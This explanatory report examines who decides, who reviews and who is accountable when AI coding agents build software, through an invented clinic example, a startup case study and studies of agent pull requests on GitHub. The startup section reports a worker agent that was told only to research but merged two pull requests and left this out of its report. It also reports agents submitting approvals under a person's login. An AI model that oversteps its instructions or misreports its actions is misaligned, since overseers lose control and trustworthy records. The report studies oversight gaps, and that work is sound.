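# Visibility, responsibility and human oversight when AI agents build software together

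## How a change passes through a team of agents

A coding agent is an AI system that plans and carries out software tasks by editing files, running commands and using other tools. Companies now often have several agents work on the same program. One agent plans, another writes the code, others test and review it, and people supervise some of the steps. This arrangement, called an agent pipeline, makes it harder to find out who decided how the program should behave, who was supposed to check that decision, and who is responsible if it causes harm.

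Early systems of this kind copied the organisation chart of a software company. Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, gave agents the jobs of product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and quality-assurance engineer, and had each hand the next a document in a fixed format. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ChatDev*, had agents converse in pairs, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out, through phases of design, coding and testing. *Think-on-Process* (2024) lists seven ChatDev roles, from chief executive to tester. Only the agreed solution passed from one ChatDev phase to the next, which kept agents from being overloaded with text but left later agents without the discussion behind the result.

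Teams now tend to have a simpler structure. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) describes the version from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. A manager agent splits up the work, child agents carry out the pieces, a separate agent reviews, and usually only one agent writes to the code.

### One change, from request to live site

In an invented example, a chain of physiotherapy clinics runs a booking website that logs people out after 15 minutes without activity. Patients complain that this happens while they are looking for their insurance papers, so a support worker files a task to extend the limit to an hour.

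The task goes into the company's repository, a shared store of the program's files and the history of every change to them. Each user has an account, and its access rights determine whether they can only read the code or also change it ("write access"). GitHub, a company that hosts repositories, lets only accounts with write access start its Copilot cloud agent, so a developer picks up the support worker's request and assigns it to the agents. Anyone with access to the repository can see the request and who assigned it. The platform keeps both, but nobody has written down what the support worker meant by "people".

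The planning agent reads the code and finds that a single setting controls the logout time for both patients and clinic staff. It could write a separate rule for patients, but it plans to change the shared setting, which is simpler. Everything that goes wrong later in the example follows from this choice, and whether a person sees it in time depends on the tool. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) compared the manuals of four coding agents with vendors' contract terms at nine points between task assignment and deployment. They found that with Copilot, a person can read the plan in the agent session (one continuous run of an agent, with its own instructions, history and access rights), but the work does not wait for anyone to do so. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has an experimental feature for teams of agents. A team member can plan its work before it edits anything,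 then ask the lead agent's session to approve the plan. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the software approves that plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it. The team member's later edits and commands still go through the tool's ordinary permission prompts.

Next the coding agent opens a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the live version alone. It changes a 15 to a 60 in one file and saves the result as a commit, a snapshot labelled with an author and a time. The diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new versions, shows one line removed and one added. The record at this step can be quite good. GitHub confines Copilot to one branch, names the agent as the commit's author and the person who made the request as co-author, signs the commit, and includes a link to the session logs. A reviewer can look in those logs for the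 agent's reasons, since the diff shows only that the number changed.

The testing agent then writes an automated check, a small program that runs against the change and reports a pass or a failure. The check simulates 59 idle minutes, confirms that the user is still logged in, and passes. No check covers staff accounts, because the plan didn't mention them separately. Tests that agents write from a plan will tend to rest on the same interpretation of the request as the plan. People can see that the check passed, and usually the log of the run. By default, GitHub does not run a repository's automated workflows on Copilot's code until someone with write access clicks a button, because those workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub advises people to inspect the change before they click. As Farrag and Saber point out, someone can complete this approval step without reading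 the change.

The branch now becomes a pull request, a proposed change submitted for checks and review, and the reviewing agent reads the diff. Yan reports that Cognition's reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each pull request that Devin writes, about 58 per cent of them severe, and that it works best when it starts with none of the coding agent's history. Cognition is describing its own product, but the benefit of leaving out the history is plausible, because a fresh reader can question things that the coding agent took for granted. However, the reviewing agent also lacks the original request and has to work backwards from the code, so the coding agent, which has the request, decides which findings to act on. At Cognition the two agents do this before a person opens the pull request. Suppose that in the example the reviewing agent objects that staff accounts will now stay open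 for an hour, and the coding agent dismisses the objection because the request said "people". A person may have to search the session logs to find out about the objection.

GitHub does not let the person who asked Copilot for a pull request approve it, so a second developer opens it and finds a one-line diff and a row of passed checks. The company also uses branch protection, a set of rules that a change must satisfy before it can enter the main line of code. GitHub's *About protected branches* lists options including a minimum number of approvals from accounts with write access and a set of checks that must pass. Together these conditions form the merge gate. By default, they do not apply to the repository's administrators.

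When the second developer approves the change, GitHub stores the exact state of the diff, so a team can choose to have later edits cancel the approval. GitHub does not store what the developer understood, and Farrag and Saber found no field in its audit log for what an approver assessed. They report that the log keeps review entries for 180 days. They also note that approvals recorded just as little information long before agents existed. When a person wrote the code, though, a colleague could at least ask the author about it.

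The next step is the merge, which accepts the pull request into the main line and leaves a lasting entry in the repository. GitHub states that a person must do this for Copilot's draft pull requests, although Farrag and Saber found an option in GitHub's desktop app that lets a user have an agent session merge a pull request as soon as the rules allow. Deployment, the last step, puts the new version on the servers that patients and staff use. Teams can require named people to release it. Deployment is also the least documented step. For three of the four tools, Farrag and Saber found no description of any record that a deployment leaves.

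Three weeks later, a receptionist walks away from a shared front-desk computer. Forty minutes after that, a visitor reads other patients' appointments off the screen. Under the old setting, the site would have logged the receptionist out by then.

### Senses of "responsible"

The clinic's managers will ask who was responsible, and they could mean at least four things.

They may be asking about causes. The planning agent's choice contributed, and so did the vague request, the dropped objection, the approval, the unattended computer and the visitor's curiosity. Causal responsibility is widely shared and carries no blame by itself. They may instead be asking whose duty it was to check the plan, or to test what happened to staff accounts. Someone can fail in a duty without causing any harm if a colleague catches the mistake, or help to cause harm while doing everything the job required, as the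 support worker arguably did.

Farrag and Saber use the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a manager, a regulator or a court. The actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum may question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An agent fits this scheme badly. Its logs may supply part of an explanation, but a forum has no obvious way of making it bear a consequence. Alenezi (2026) concludes in *From Determinism to Delegation* that accountability moves from writing the code to owning the outcome, so that engineers answer for what they let through. That rule may be workable, but only if engineers can find out what they are letting through.

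Finally, liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. A patient whose appointments the visitor read might seek compensation from the clinic company, whatever the company's inquiry concluded about its developers.

Farrag and Saber summarise two ideas from the literature on automation about what happens when these senses of responsibility diverge. One is the philosopher Andreas Matthias's responsibility gap, which arises when the operator of a system cannot fully predict its behaviour, so the usual conditions for holding a person responsible fail, while the machine cannot bear responsibility either. In the clinic example the gap is doubtful, because the plan was available and a developer who read it could have predicted the result. The case for a gap would be much stronger if the agents had produced hundreds of such plans that day, or had kept none of them.

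Matthias worries that nobody properly fits the blame, but Madeleine Elish, a social scientist who studies automation, described an almost opposite outcome, which she called a moral crumple zone. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure despite having had little real control, much as a car's crumple zone buckles in a crash to protect the passengers. At the clinic, the blame could fall on the second developer, whose name stands beside the approval, or on the receptionist, who left the computer unattended and had no idea that the 15 minutes had become an hour. Farrag and Saber add that with coding agents, a person's control is limited more by how somebody configured the tools than by the person's own attention or skill. An inquiry that looks only at whether the approver was careful would miss the effect of the configuration.

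### Approving each step, or supervising

How much control the developers had depends on the kind of oversight the company chose. At one extreme, a person approves every action, as in GitHub's command-line version of Copilot, whose manual describes a permission prompt before each one. At the other, a person says what they want and judges the finished product.

Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, calls these positions "in the loop" and "outside the loop" and argues for a third, "on the loop", in which people set up and maintain the instructions, checks and limits that agents work under. The difference is clearest when someone dislikes a result. A developer in the loop who spotted the problem with staff accounts would correct that one change, while a developer on the loop would alter the setup. For instance, they could require every plan that touches login rules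 to list the kinds of account it affects, and have agents wait for a person to review the plan if staff accounts are among them.

Morris mainly argues that agents produce code faster than people can inspect it, so a person who insists on reading everything holds up the work. This is a good argument, but a limited one, because someone has to think of a rule before it can catch anything, and nobody at the clinic had thought of this one until the visitor read the screen. Morris also expects that people will eventually let agents propose improvements to the setup and approve some of them automatically, and concedes that for routine work this may look much like having no human in the loop.

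Alenezi calculates that if a task has 20 dependent steps and each succeeds independently 95 per cent of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 36 per cent of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times). Alenezi takes this as a reason for human checkpoints along the way. The formula leaves out repair, so a pipeline in which later agents catch earlier mistakes would do better. Such a pipeline would not have helped the clinic much, because the agents there caught the mistake and then persuaded themselves to disregard it.

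The two kinds of oversight also make people responsible for different things. Someone who approves each step can fairly be questioned about a particular change. A supervisor may never have seen that change, but can answer for the limits on the agents and for monitoring whether they hold. Problems arise when a company has staff supervise its agents and then, after a failure, questions those staff as if they had approved every line.

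### Writing the duties down

One remedy is to assign duties beforehand. Project managers have long used a responsibility matrix called RACI, after its four roles, and *Facilitating Trustworthy Human-Agent Collaboration in LLM-based Multi-Agent System oriented Software Engineering* (Ronanki, 2025) adapts it to mixed teams of people and agents. The responsible party (R) does the work. The accountable party (A) assigns the task and must validate the result before it counts as complete. Consulted parties (C) give input, which a responsible agent must take into account but a responsible person may weigh as they see fit. Informed parties (I) are told about the task but don't have to act. "Responsible" here means only doing the work, so an agent can hold that role. Ronanki's central rule is that an agent may be responsible for a task only if at least one human is accountable for it.

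For the change to the logout time, a matrix on these lines might look like this:

| Task | Support worker | Assigning developer | Approving developer | Planning agent | Coding agent | Testing agent | Reviewing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the request | R | A | – | I | – | – | – |
| Plan the change | C | A | I | R | I | – | – |
| Write the code | – | A | – | C | R | – | – |
| Test it | – | A | – | – | I | R | – |
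| Review the diff | – | I | A | – | C | – | R |
| Approve | – | I | R, A | – | – | – | C |
| Merge and deploy | I | R, A | I | – | – | – | – |

The C in the support worker's column is probably the most useful cell. If the planning agent had been required to consult the support worker, someone might have asked whether "people" included staff. The matrix also shows that the assigning developer had a duty to validate the plan, so the approving developer does not have to answer for it alone.

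The scheme also has weaknesses. Ronanki presented it as work in progress that had not yet been validated empirically, and illustrated it only for the planning phase of a hypothetical project. That example breaks one of the scheme's own rules, which allows a task to have no accountable party only if agents have no influence on the result. Nobody is accountable for the product roadmap, although two agents are consulted on it. The method also begins by listing the people and agents needed to complete a task. The clinic's receptionists are not needed to change a logout time, so they would get no column, and nobody would have the job of telling them. Finally, putting an A beside someone's name does not give them the time or means to check anything. A company that makes someone accountable without providing both has chosen its moral crumple zone in advance, because that person will take the blame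 for failures they had little power to prevent.

### Why this is a matter of fairness

Discussions of fairness in AI mostly concern outputs, such as whether a model treats men and women alike. *Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering* (Yang-Smith, de Souza Santos and Abdellatif, 2026) extends the term to the visibility of decisions, the allocation of responsibility and human oversight in software teams that use several agents. The clinic example suggests why a missing log entry can be a matter of fairness as well as engineering.

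A manager who reviews the records will judge the developer for approving the change, without seeing that the agents had raised the problem and dropped it. If the company responds by telling approvers to read every session log, they take on extra work created by the agents' speed, while others benefit from the time saved. The receptionist may be reprimanded for relying on a safeguard that somebody removed without telling anyone. In each case, a person is worse off because of a decision they did not make and could not see, and they have little basis for contesting the judgment. The patients, who had no part in any of these decisions, depend on the same records to learn why a stranger could read their appointments. Research on code review between people had already distinguished four kinds of fairness, so the idea that a review can wrong someone even when the code turns out well predates agents.

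## Bashi AI: approvals that do not show who decided

At the clinic, a second developer approved the change, and nobody could tell how much that developer had understood. At Bashi AI, a real company, the records do not show whether a person made the decision to approve a change at all. Bashi AI is a London startup whose software helps credit funds assess borrowers. The software extracts figures from a borrower's financial documents and drafts a memo, and an analyst then makes the lending decision. Adam Manji, the technical lead, builds the software with two engineers. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined all 786 pull requests that the team merged from 21 July to 16 October 2026.

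He linked 657 of the pull requests to agents. Of these, 229 carry an explicit marker, such as a line naming the agent as co-author. He inferred the other 428 because they came from his own account, which agents used to do nearly all of his work. He checked 342 of those inferences against saved transcripts of agent sessions, and in 330 cases a session had opened the pull request. The figure of 657 doesn't measure how much of the code agents wrote. It may also be too low, since the engineers used agents and did not always mark the result.

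### Four roles and one login

All the agents ran in Claude Code, and Manji kept many sessions going at once. An orchestrator session kept the list of active work, wrote instructions for other sessions, combined their results and carried out merges. A project-management session looked over pull requests, drafted messages for Manji and submitted approvals. Each lane session handled one area, such as a feature or a data task. Workers were agents that another session started for a single step. Every session began with a written brief and ended with a written hand-off.

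None of these agents had its own GitHub account. Manji's sessions used his login, and the engineers' sessions used theirs. Convenience was probably one reason, because an agent on someone's computer can use the login already there, while a separate identity has to be created and configured. Manji also meant the process to work this way, with the project-management session submitting approvals for him. His account could open, review and merge pull requests and change the branch protection rules, so his sessions could do all of that too.

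### Why an auditor takes an approval for a second person

Bashi's prospective clients wanted to know how it would protect their confidential documents, so the company began preparing for a SOC 2 audit. In this type of audit, an independent accountant reports on the controls a service company uses to keep its systems secure. The standards come from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. Criterion CC8.1 of its *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) requires a company to authorise, test and approve changes to its software. The criteria distinguish a type 1 audit, which assesses whether the controls are well designed, from a type 2 audit, which also tests whether they worked in practice.

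CC8.1 doesn't require two people to be involved. Each company writes its own controls, and the auditor examines those. For example, *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025), about METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists a control that requires changes to be reviewed and approved before release but doesn't specify who must review them. Bashi chose a stricter control, under which a change could enter the main branch or go live only through a pull request that had passed a required automated check and been approved by an account other than the author's.

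Bashi's rule is based on separation of duties. *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, explains this as the principle that no user should have enough privileges to misuse a system alone. For example, whoever authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. One version is the two-person rule, under which any authorised user can take the first step and any other authorised user can take the second. According to *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, by the audit firm Wolf & Company, the AICPA's 2022 guidance applies the principle to software changes, so that people cannot approve or test their own work.

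Software that enforces the two-person rule can only compare accounts, so it works as long as each account stands for one person. That was a reasonable assumption for decades.

Auditors make the same assumption when they check the rule afterwards. In the report on QuesTek (2026), the auditor inspected the tickets for a sample of code changes and concluded that someone other than the author had reviewed each one. The auditor of the forum-software company CDCK (2026) describes inspection as a search through records for items such as "signatures, approvals, or logged events". That auditor also interviews staff and watches them work. At Bashi, an auditor could not learn about the agents from the sampled records alone, but might learn about them quickly by asking Manji how approvals happened.

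### Testing the gate

GitHub was supposed to enforce Bashi's rule, but Manji did not rely on that. He wrote a test that recalculates, from GitHub's stored records, whether each merge had the evidence it needed.

A pull request passes the test only if its last commit, which is the version that was merged, meets two conditions. First, an account other than the author's must have approved that commit before the merge. The approval doesn't count if anyone dismissed it or if the same reviewer later submitted a different verdict. Second, the latest run of the required check on that commit, counting only runs that started before the merge, must have finished successfully before the merge.

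The exact version matters because code often changes after someone has approved it. From 28 September onwards, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals at Bashi because a later commit had changed the pull request. Some of those commits only brought a branch up to date, but 26 added new work to what the reviewer had approved. Timing matters too, because a check that passes after a merge can't have been a reason for merging.

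Leaving out a bot that updates outside software packages, the results were:

| Period in 2026 | Merges with both approval and check | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Setup, 21 July to 27 September | 103 of 391 | 26% |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 41 of 59 | 69% |
| Enforced, from 3 October, all branches | 267 of 273 | 98% |
| Enforced, from 3 October, main branch only | 263 of 263 | 100% |

The low figure for the setup period mostly reflects missing approvals, since the required check had passed before 379 of the 391 merges. In 264 cases, nobody but the author had approved the change before it was merged, and administrators could merge without approval. Bashi was still building its process then, so these merges broke none of the team's rules at the time. The later merges that failed the test took place outside the gate, mostly as deliberate exceptions. On the main branch, every merge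 from 3 October onward passed the test.

### What the perfect record leaves out

In all 263 passes, an account other than the author's had approved the change. In 192 of them, that account belonged to one of the engineers, who were usually approving work that Manji's sessions had submitted. In the other 71, the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and an agent session had submitted each of those approvals. In 57 of the 71, the engineer's change also carried agent markers. In these cases, an agent had worked on the code and another had submitted the approval, but GitHub's record looked the same as if one colleague had checked another's work.

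Manji established this by matching approval commands in the session transcripts to events on GitHub. He checked a random sample of 15 approval matches by hand, and all were right. However, a command shows only that a session submitted the approval. Manji reports that he made some of the decisions himself and had a session pass them on, and left others to sessions with instructions to review critically. He kept no record of which were which.

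So it is unknown who decided the 71 approvals. A person may have considered those changes, so it would be a mistake to call them unreviewed merges. The other 192 approvals aren't proof of human judgement, because Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers and one of the engineers reports using agents to draft reviews.

The project-management session did review an engineer's code before approving it, and most of its approvals went through a script that approved changes only if every automated check had passed on the latest version. The script was sensible but added little independent evidence, because the gate already required a passed check. A second reviewer is supposed to judge whether the change is a good idea, and here that judgement came from Manji, a model, or some mixture of the two.

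An account's identity and the authority to decide are therefore separate, and GitHub stores only the account's identity. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) reports a similar gap in public repositories. In the rare cases where an agent could merge changes, the logs recorded who carried out the merge but not who had decided on it. The gap is wider at Bashi because the agent's part in the approval doesn't appear on GitHub either.

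This affects what Manji can be accountable for. He can explain why he set up the process as he did, and the idea of a moral crumple zone fits him poorly because he had the power to change that process. But if someone asked why he had accepted a particular one of the 71 changes, he might not be able to say whether he had. By 16 October, 43 of those merges had reached the live product. Manji expects an auditor to conclude that the technical lead approved them. An engineer could reasonably conclude the same, and believe that a senior colleague had shared responsibility for the work.

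### Instructions that agents could ignore

Written instructions may not be enough to make agents leave certain decisions to the lead. On 19 August, one of Bashi's worker agents was assigned only research and explicitly told to report back and take no action, but it merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. Its report did not mention this, and the team found out through a routine query.

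After mistakes like this one, the team wrote corrections into files for later sessions to read. Manji counted 45 such corrections from 21 September to 8 October. A technical mechanism fully backed 3 of them and partly backed another 7. The remaining 35 existed only as text, which could not affect a session that never received the file. The exact split is uncertain because a model helped sort the corrections and nobody independently repeated the sorting, but it would take many errors to change the finding that most corrections had no technical backing.

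From 3 October, branch protection blocked unapproved merges into the main branch. A session could still merge an approved pull request against its instructions, because its login had permission. GitHub (2026) describes the same limit in a feature that lets agents suggest changes to a project's task list and wait for a person to accept them. It calls these approvals "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to edit the list can skip the suggestion and make the change.

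Agents can also act too fast for anyone to step in. All six failures in the enforced period occurred on 14 October. Agents had split a redesign of the website's front end into eight connected pull requests, and an engineer had approved all eight. The orchestrator then merged seven of them into working branches in 58 seconds. Bashi had deliberately left these branches outside the gate. Each merge changed the version of the next pull request, so the orchestrator merged six of the seven with approvals for older versions, before the required check had started on the new ones. All six checks later passed.

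The harm was slight. The combined change, 1,325 lines across 56 files, still had to pass the gate to reach the main branch, and it passed with a new approval and a new check. Manji concedes that a person running a short script could have merged the seven changes just as fast. But GitHub attributes all of these merges to him, and anyone reading the history would conclude that the technical lead had merged six changes on outdated approvals. It is also impossible to tell whether the engineer examined the combined change as closely as the eight separate approvals suggest.

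### What the engineers read

On 18 October, Manji asked the two engineers how they reviewed, and neither said they read everything. Asked to rate from 1 to 5 whether they had read and understood every changed line of agent-built pull requests, one answered 3 and the other 4.

The engineer who answered 3, whom Manji calls E1, uses review agents that read the diff, run the tests and draft the review. E1 reads their findings and the exact text that will appear under E1's name, then decides whether the review is fit to post. E1 still decides whether to block a change and what deserves follow-up work, but leaves the line-by-line reading to agents and automated checks, along with jobs like confirming that nothing has changed since the last approval. The other engineer, E2, checks the tests that an agent has written and looks for needless complexity.

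This is considerable delegation, but E1 describes a definite point at which a person checks the findings and makes a decision, unlike what happened on Manji's account. GitHub shows E1's approvals and Manji's in the same form, so someone comparing the two in the record could not tell them apart.

Both engineers thought review was most useful when they compared a change with something outside the diff. E1 ran one test five times and saw it fail three times, although the official check had passed, which E1 called "green by luck". E2 had found it valuable to try boundary values, the extreme inputs at which programs often go wrong, and thought that reading only the diff, "like a model would", added little. The clinic's mistake fits this pattern, since nothing in the one-line diff showed that receptionists depended on the old logout time. The mistake also suggests a weakness in E1's method, because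 a person who checks an agent's findings may confirm that each one is correct and still miss problems the agent missed.

Even a careful human judgement could be lost at the gate, because it counts approvals regardless of their wording. On 16 October, just after the study's cutoff, E1 approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition, written in the approval text, that someone fix an invalid figure the program would otherwise accept as valid. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged through Manji's account without the fix. E1 later opened a separate pull request to repair one of them. Such an error is serious for a company whose product reports borrowers' finances. Manji advises putting conditions in a formal request for changes, which GitHub treats differently from an approval.

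The engineers' workload also grew once the rule applied to everyone. From 28 September, their accounts gave 72 per cent of the approvals that still stood. On days when an engineer approved anything, the median was 6.5 approvals. Nobody measured the hours they spent reviewing, so it is unclear whether the work was too much for them.

### How far one startup's records can be trusted

Manji was studying his own practice. He directed the agents, held administrator rights, chose which incidents to write down, and used Claude to help analyse the data and draft the paper. He also manages the two engineers who answered the survey, and they had little anonymity in a team of three, so they may have described the process more kindly than they would have to a stranger. Because there were only two of them, their answers illustrate how review can work but cannot establish how common any habit is.

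The main figures are more reliable, because they come from GitHub's records and from transcripts, and because they are unflattering to the person who published them. But outsiders can't check them, as the code and transcripts are confidential, and no auditor has assessed any of the evidence. The transcripts go back only to 14 September, since Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days, and the enforced period lasted two weeks. The study is good evidence that a flawless approval record can conceal who decided. It doesn't show how many other companies have such records, though any team whose agents use people's logins could produce one.

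### Separating the agent from the person

The most obvious remedy is to give each agent its own identity. The developer Poehnelt recommends this because a team can then set different review rules for the agent's pull requests and list all of its changes with a single command. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* warns of the same problem in accounting, where agents' use of shared service accounts can weaken the audit trail.

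A separate identity would have shown that an agent submitted those 71 approvals, but it would not have stopped them from counting. As Manji points out, the GitHub permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it review them. GitHub had made agent approval an official option on 1 September, a month before Bashi's enforced period began. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), an administrator can allow Copilot's approvals to count toward the number a repository requires. The option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. The record would then correctly show which account approved a change, but a company could satisfy a two-account rule without a second person looking at it.

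For that reason Manji also proposes that only people should be able to give the required approvals. GitHub lets a team keep a list of "code owners", whose approval the merge gate can require. If the list contains only people, agents can still comment, review and merge, but their approvals won't satisfy the rule. Only people would be able to change the protection settings. This is the strongest of Manji's proposals, because the platform enforces the limit and it doesn't depend on an agent following its brief. It works only if the agents can't use the owners' logins. If Manji were a code owner and his sessions still ran under his account, their approvals would still count as his.

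Personal approval looks manageable for a company of Bashi's size. Seventy-one merges over two weeks is about five a day, and Manji could have approved those himself, although reading them properly would have taken longer. It would be much harder at Anthropic, which reports merging over 30,000 changes a day.

Manji's remaining proposal is to record which session submitted each action and who decided on it. If an agent can write that record, it is only the agent's claim, so the evidence has to come through a channel that agents cannot use, such as an approval from an account that no agent can access. Even then, a person can approve without reading, so Manji wants teams to state what an approval means. Going by E1's description, an engineer's approval at Bashi means that a person checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, but not necessarily that anyone read every line. Clients might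 find that less reassuring than what they had imagined, but they could at least decide whether it was enough.

Bashi has not yet tried most of this. Three days after the study's cutoff, its agents were still using Manji's login. He planned to give them their own identities before the auditor tested the company's controls, and to disclose the agent-submitted approvals in the system description that accompanies the audit.

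## Public GitHub projects: who reviews what agents submit

Bashi's records cover three people and 786 merges. Public GitHub projects offer far more material, because anyone can read their pull requests and the comments, commits and merges that followed. But researchers can't question everyone involved, as Manji could with his engineers, so they have to infer from this material who did the work and who looked at it.

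Most of the research draws on one dataset, *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) from 116,211 repositories, up to 1 August 2025. Studies of review mostly use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). For this subset, the dataset also includes comments, review verdicts and full timelines.

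Codex accounts for 21,799 of the subset's pull requests. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of the total comes from 22 repositories, with 8,913 pull requests from a single one. An average over the whole subset may therefore reflect a few projects' habits more than open source in general.

### How researchers recognise an agent

AIDev identifies agents' work by marks that agents leave by default. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) lists the searches used for the first version. Li, Zhang and Hassan found Devin by its GitHub account, Codex and Cursor by branch names beginning with "codex/" or "cursor/", and Copilot by its branch name and login. For Claude Code, they searched for a line naming Claude as co-author.

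The account alone would often not have identified the agent, because pull requests from Claude Code and Codex, and most of those from Cursor, appear under the developer's own account, according to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). If the developer also renames the branch or leaves out the co-author line, the search misses the agent. At Bashi, such a search would have missed about two-thirds of the pull requests that Manji linked to agents.

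These omissions distort comparisons as well as totals, because unmarked agent work ends up in the human group. Likewise, if an agent posts a review through a person's login, researchers will usually count it as a human review.

### What the 61.4 per cent figure counts

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined who commented on the 33,596 agent pull requests. They compared these with human pull requests from repositories that had both kinds, after removing 1,044 that bots or agents had actually created. The table gives each outcome as a share of all pull requests in the group, calculated from the paper's counts.

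| Recorded review | Agent pull requests, whole subset (33,596) | Agent pull requests, shared repositories (9,616) | Human pull requests, shared repositories (5,574) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| People and agents | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |

The 61.4 per cent figure is the share of agent pull requests without recorded review by anyone, human or AI. A later paper, *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026), cites it as the share without recorded human review. That share is 84 per cent, because it also includes pull requests that only agents reviewed.

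The corrected figure looks worse, but comparing agent pull requests with human ones makes it less alarming. In the shared repositories, people took a visible part in nearly the same share of agent pull requests (30.1 per cent) as human ones (30.8 per cent). In the rest of the subset, about 74 per cent of agent pull requests had no recorded review. The 61.4 per cent figure therefore depends heavily on which projects are in the sample, and it is weak evidence that people neglect a change because an agent wrote it. However, the comparison doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

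A missing review record also doesn't prove that nobody read the code. A maintainer, one of the people who run a project, can read a diff and merge it without commenting. A developer who runs Codex or Claude Code on their own computer may have read the code before the pull request existed. Duma and colleagues acknowledge that they count a silent approval as no review, because they couldn't tell the two apart.

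The study may also have missed some visible reviews. It analysed 39,122 comments, which matches the number of general discussion comments in AIDev. AIDev stores 28,875 review verdicts and 19,450 comments on particular lines of code in separate tables. If the study used only the discussion comments, it would have counted a pull request with a formal approval but no discussion as unreviewed.

### Judging the code or steering the agent

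The people who did comment were not always assessing the code. Duma and colleagues used text patterns to sort the 11,118 human comments on agent pull requests. About 28 per cent told an agent what to do, as in "@coderabbit fix lint failure", which asks a reviewing agent to correct a formatting error. Another 7 per cent operated automated tools, for example to rerun tests. The researchers classed the remaining 65 per cent as human review.

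That category is broader than its name suggests. It includes detailed criticism of a design, but also "thanks", "lgtm" (looks good to me) and requests to close the pull request. The researchers tried to separate such remarks from real evaluation but couldn't do so reliably. So at most 65 per cent of the comments evaluated the code, and the true share could be much lower. A manual check of 800 comments found that 96.5 per cent were in the right category, but it didn't measure how many evaluated the code.

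In the shared repositories, steering made up 26 per cent of human comments on pull requests by agents and under 2 per cent on pull requests by humans. Steering is a form of oversight. Someone who tells an agent to handle an empty input has probably read the code and noticed a gap, although "fix the failing test" requires only a glance at the test result. But a person who directs the changes is also partly their author. If the same person then merges the result, nobody independent has judged it, even if the pull request contains a long conversation between that person and the agent.

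### Who started the work and who merged it

*Collaborator or Assistant?* classifies 29,585 completed pull requests from AIDev by who started them and who approved them. Chung and Hassan counted whoever made the first commit as the initiator and whichever account merged the pull request as the approver, so an "approver" may not have submitted an approving review. Agents started at least 96 per cent of the pull requests with Cursor, Devin and Copilot, while people started at least 95.6 per cent of those with Codex and Claude Code.

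Chung and Hassan conclude that the first three tools act like collaborators that take the initiative, and the other two like assistants that people direct. This distinction may largely reflect whose login each tool uses. They identified agents by account type and name, but Codex commits appear under the developer's login, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues report that fewer than 2 per cent of them carry any marker. Even if Codex wrote an entire change by itself, the classification would still show that a person had started it.

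The same problem affects the finding that people kept control of merging. Accounts classified as automated carried out only 54 merges, or 0.24 per cent of the total. In 33 of these, a person had completed a review first and the software only carried out the merge. The other 21 had no recorded review, though a person might have set up automatic merging in advance. Chung and Hassan treat these 21 as an upper limit on merges that agents decided on themselves. But the limit holds only if agents never merged through people's accounts, and at Bashi they routinely did.

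A merge under a person's name therefore doesn't prove that a person examined the change, or even clicked the button. A review stage doesn't prove that anyone examined the change either. Chung and Hassan found that 90 per cent of Copilot's pull requests entered review, while 76.5 per cent of those from Codex went from initial development to a final outcome without entering review. But they counted a pull request as entering review as soon as someone requested one, whether or not anyone responded. They also point out that a 30-second "looks good to me" and a careful reading look identical in a timeline.

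### Rejections, merges and later fixes

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 717 agent pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars to learn why they were merged or rejected. Two people independently classified each pull request.

Of the 353 rejected pull requests, 35.7 per cent showed a clear failure by the agent, such as broken tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2 per cent were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work or being inactive for a long time. The remaining 33.1 per cent had no visible reason for rejection. A rejection rate is therefore a poor measure of an agent's mistakes, and it would be an unfair measure of the developer who used the agent, especially if the project never explained its decision.

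Of the 364 merged pull requests, 79.1 per cent had no visible round of feedback and revision. In 7.7 per cent, a reviewer gave feedback and the agent revised its work, and in another 7.7 per cent a reviewer added commits of their own. The rest were unclear. Where there was no feedback, the data don't show whether someone read the code and found it good enough or nobody read it, although Peralta and colleagues describe the sample as human-reviewed. They excluded pull requests that only bots had reviewed, but appear to have kept many with no comments from anyone.

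Later fixes offer another way to judge whether these changes were ready to merge. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched for pull requests that fixed problems introduced by any of 6,774 merged agent pull requests. Two people classified a sample of the possible fixes, and a language model classified the rest. A human also checked 60 cases that the model had classified as fixes and agreed with 54.

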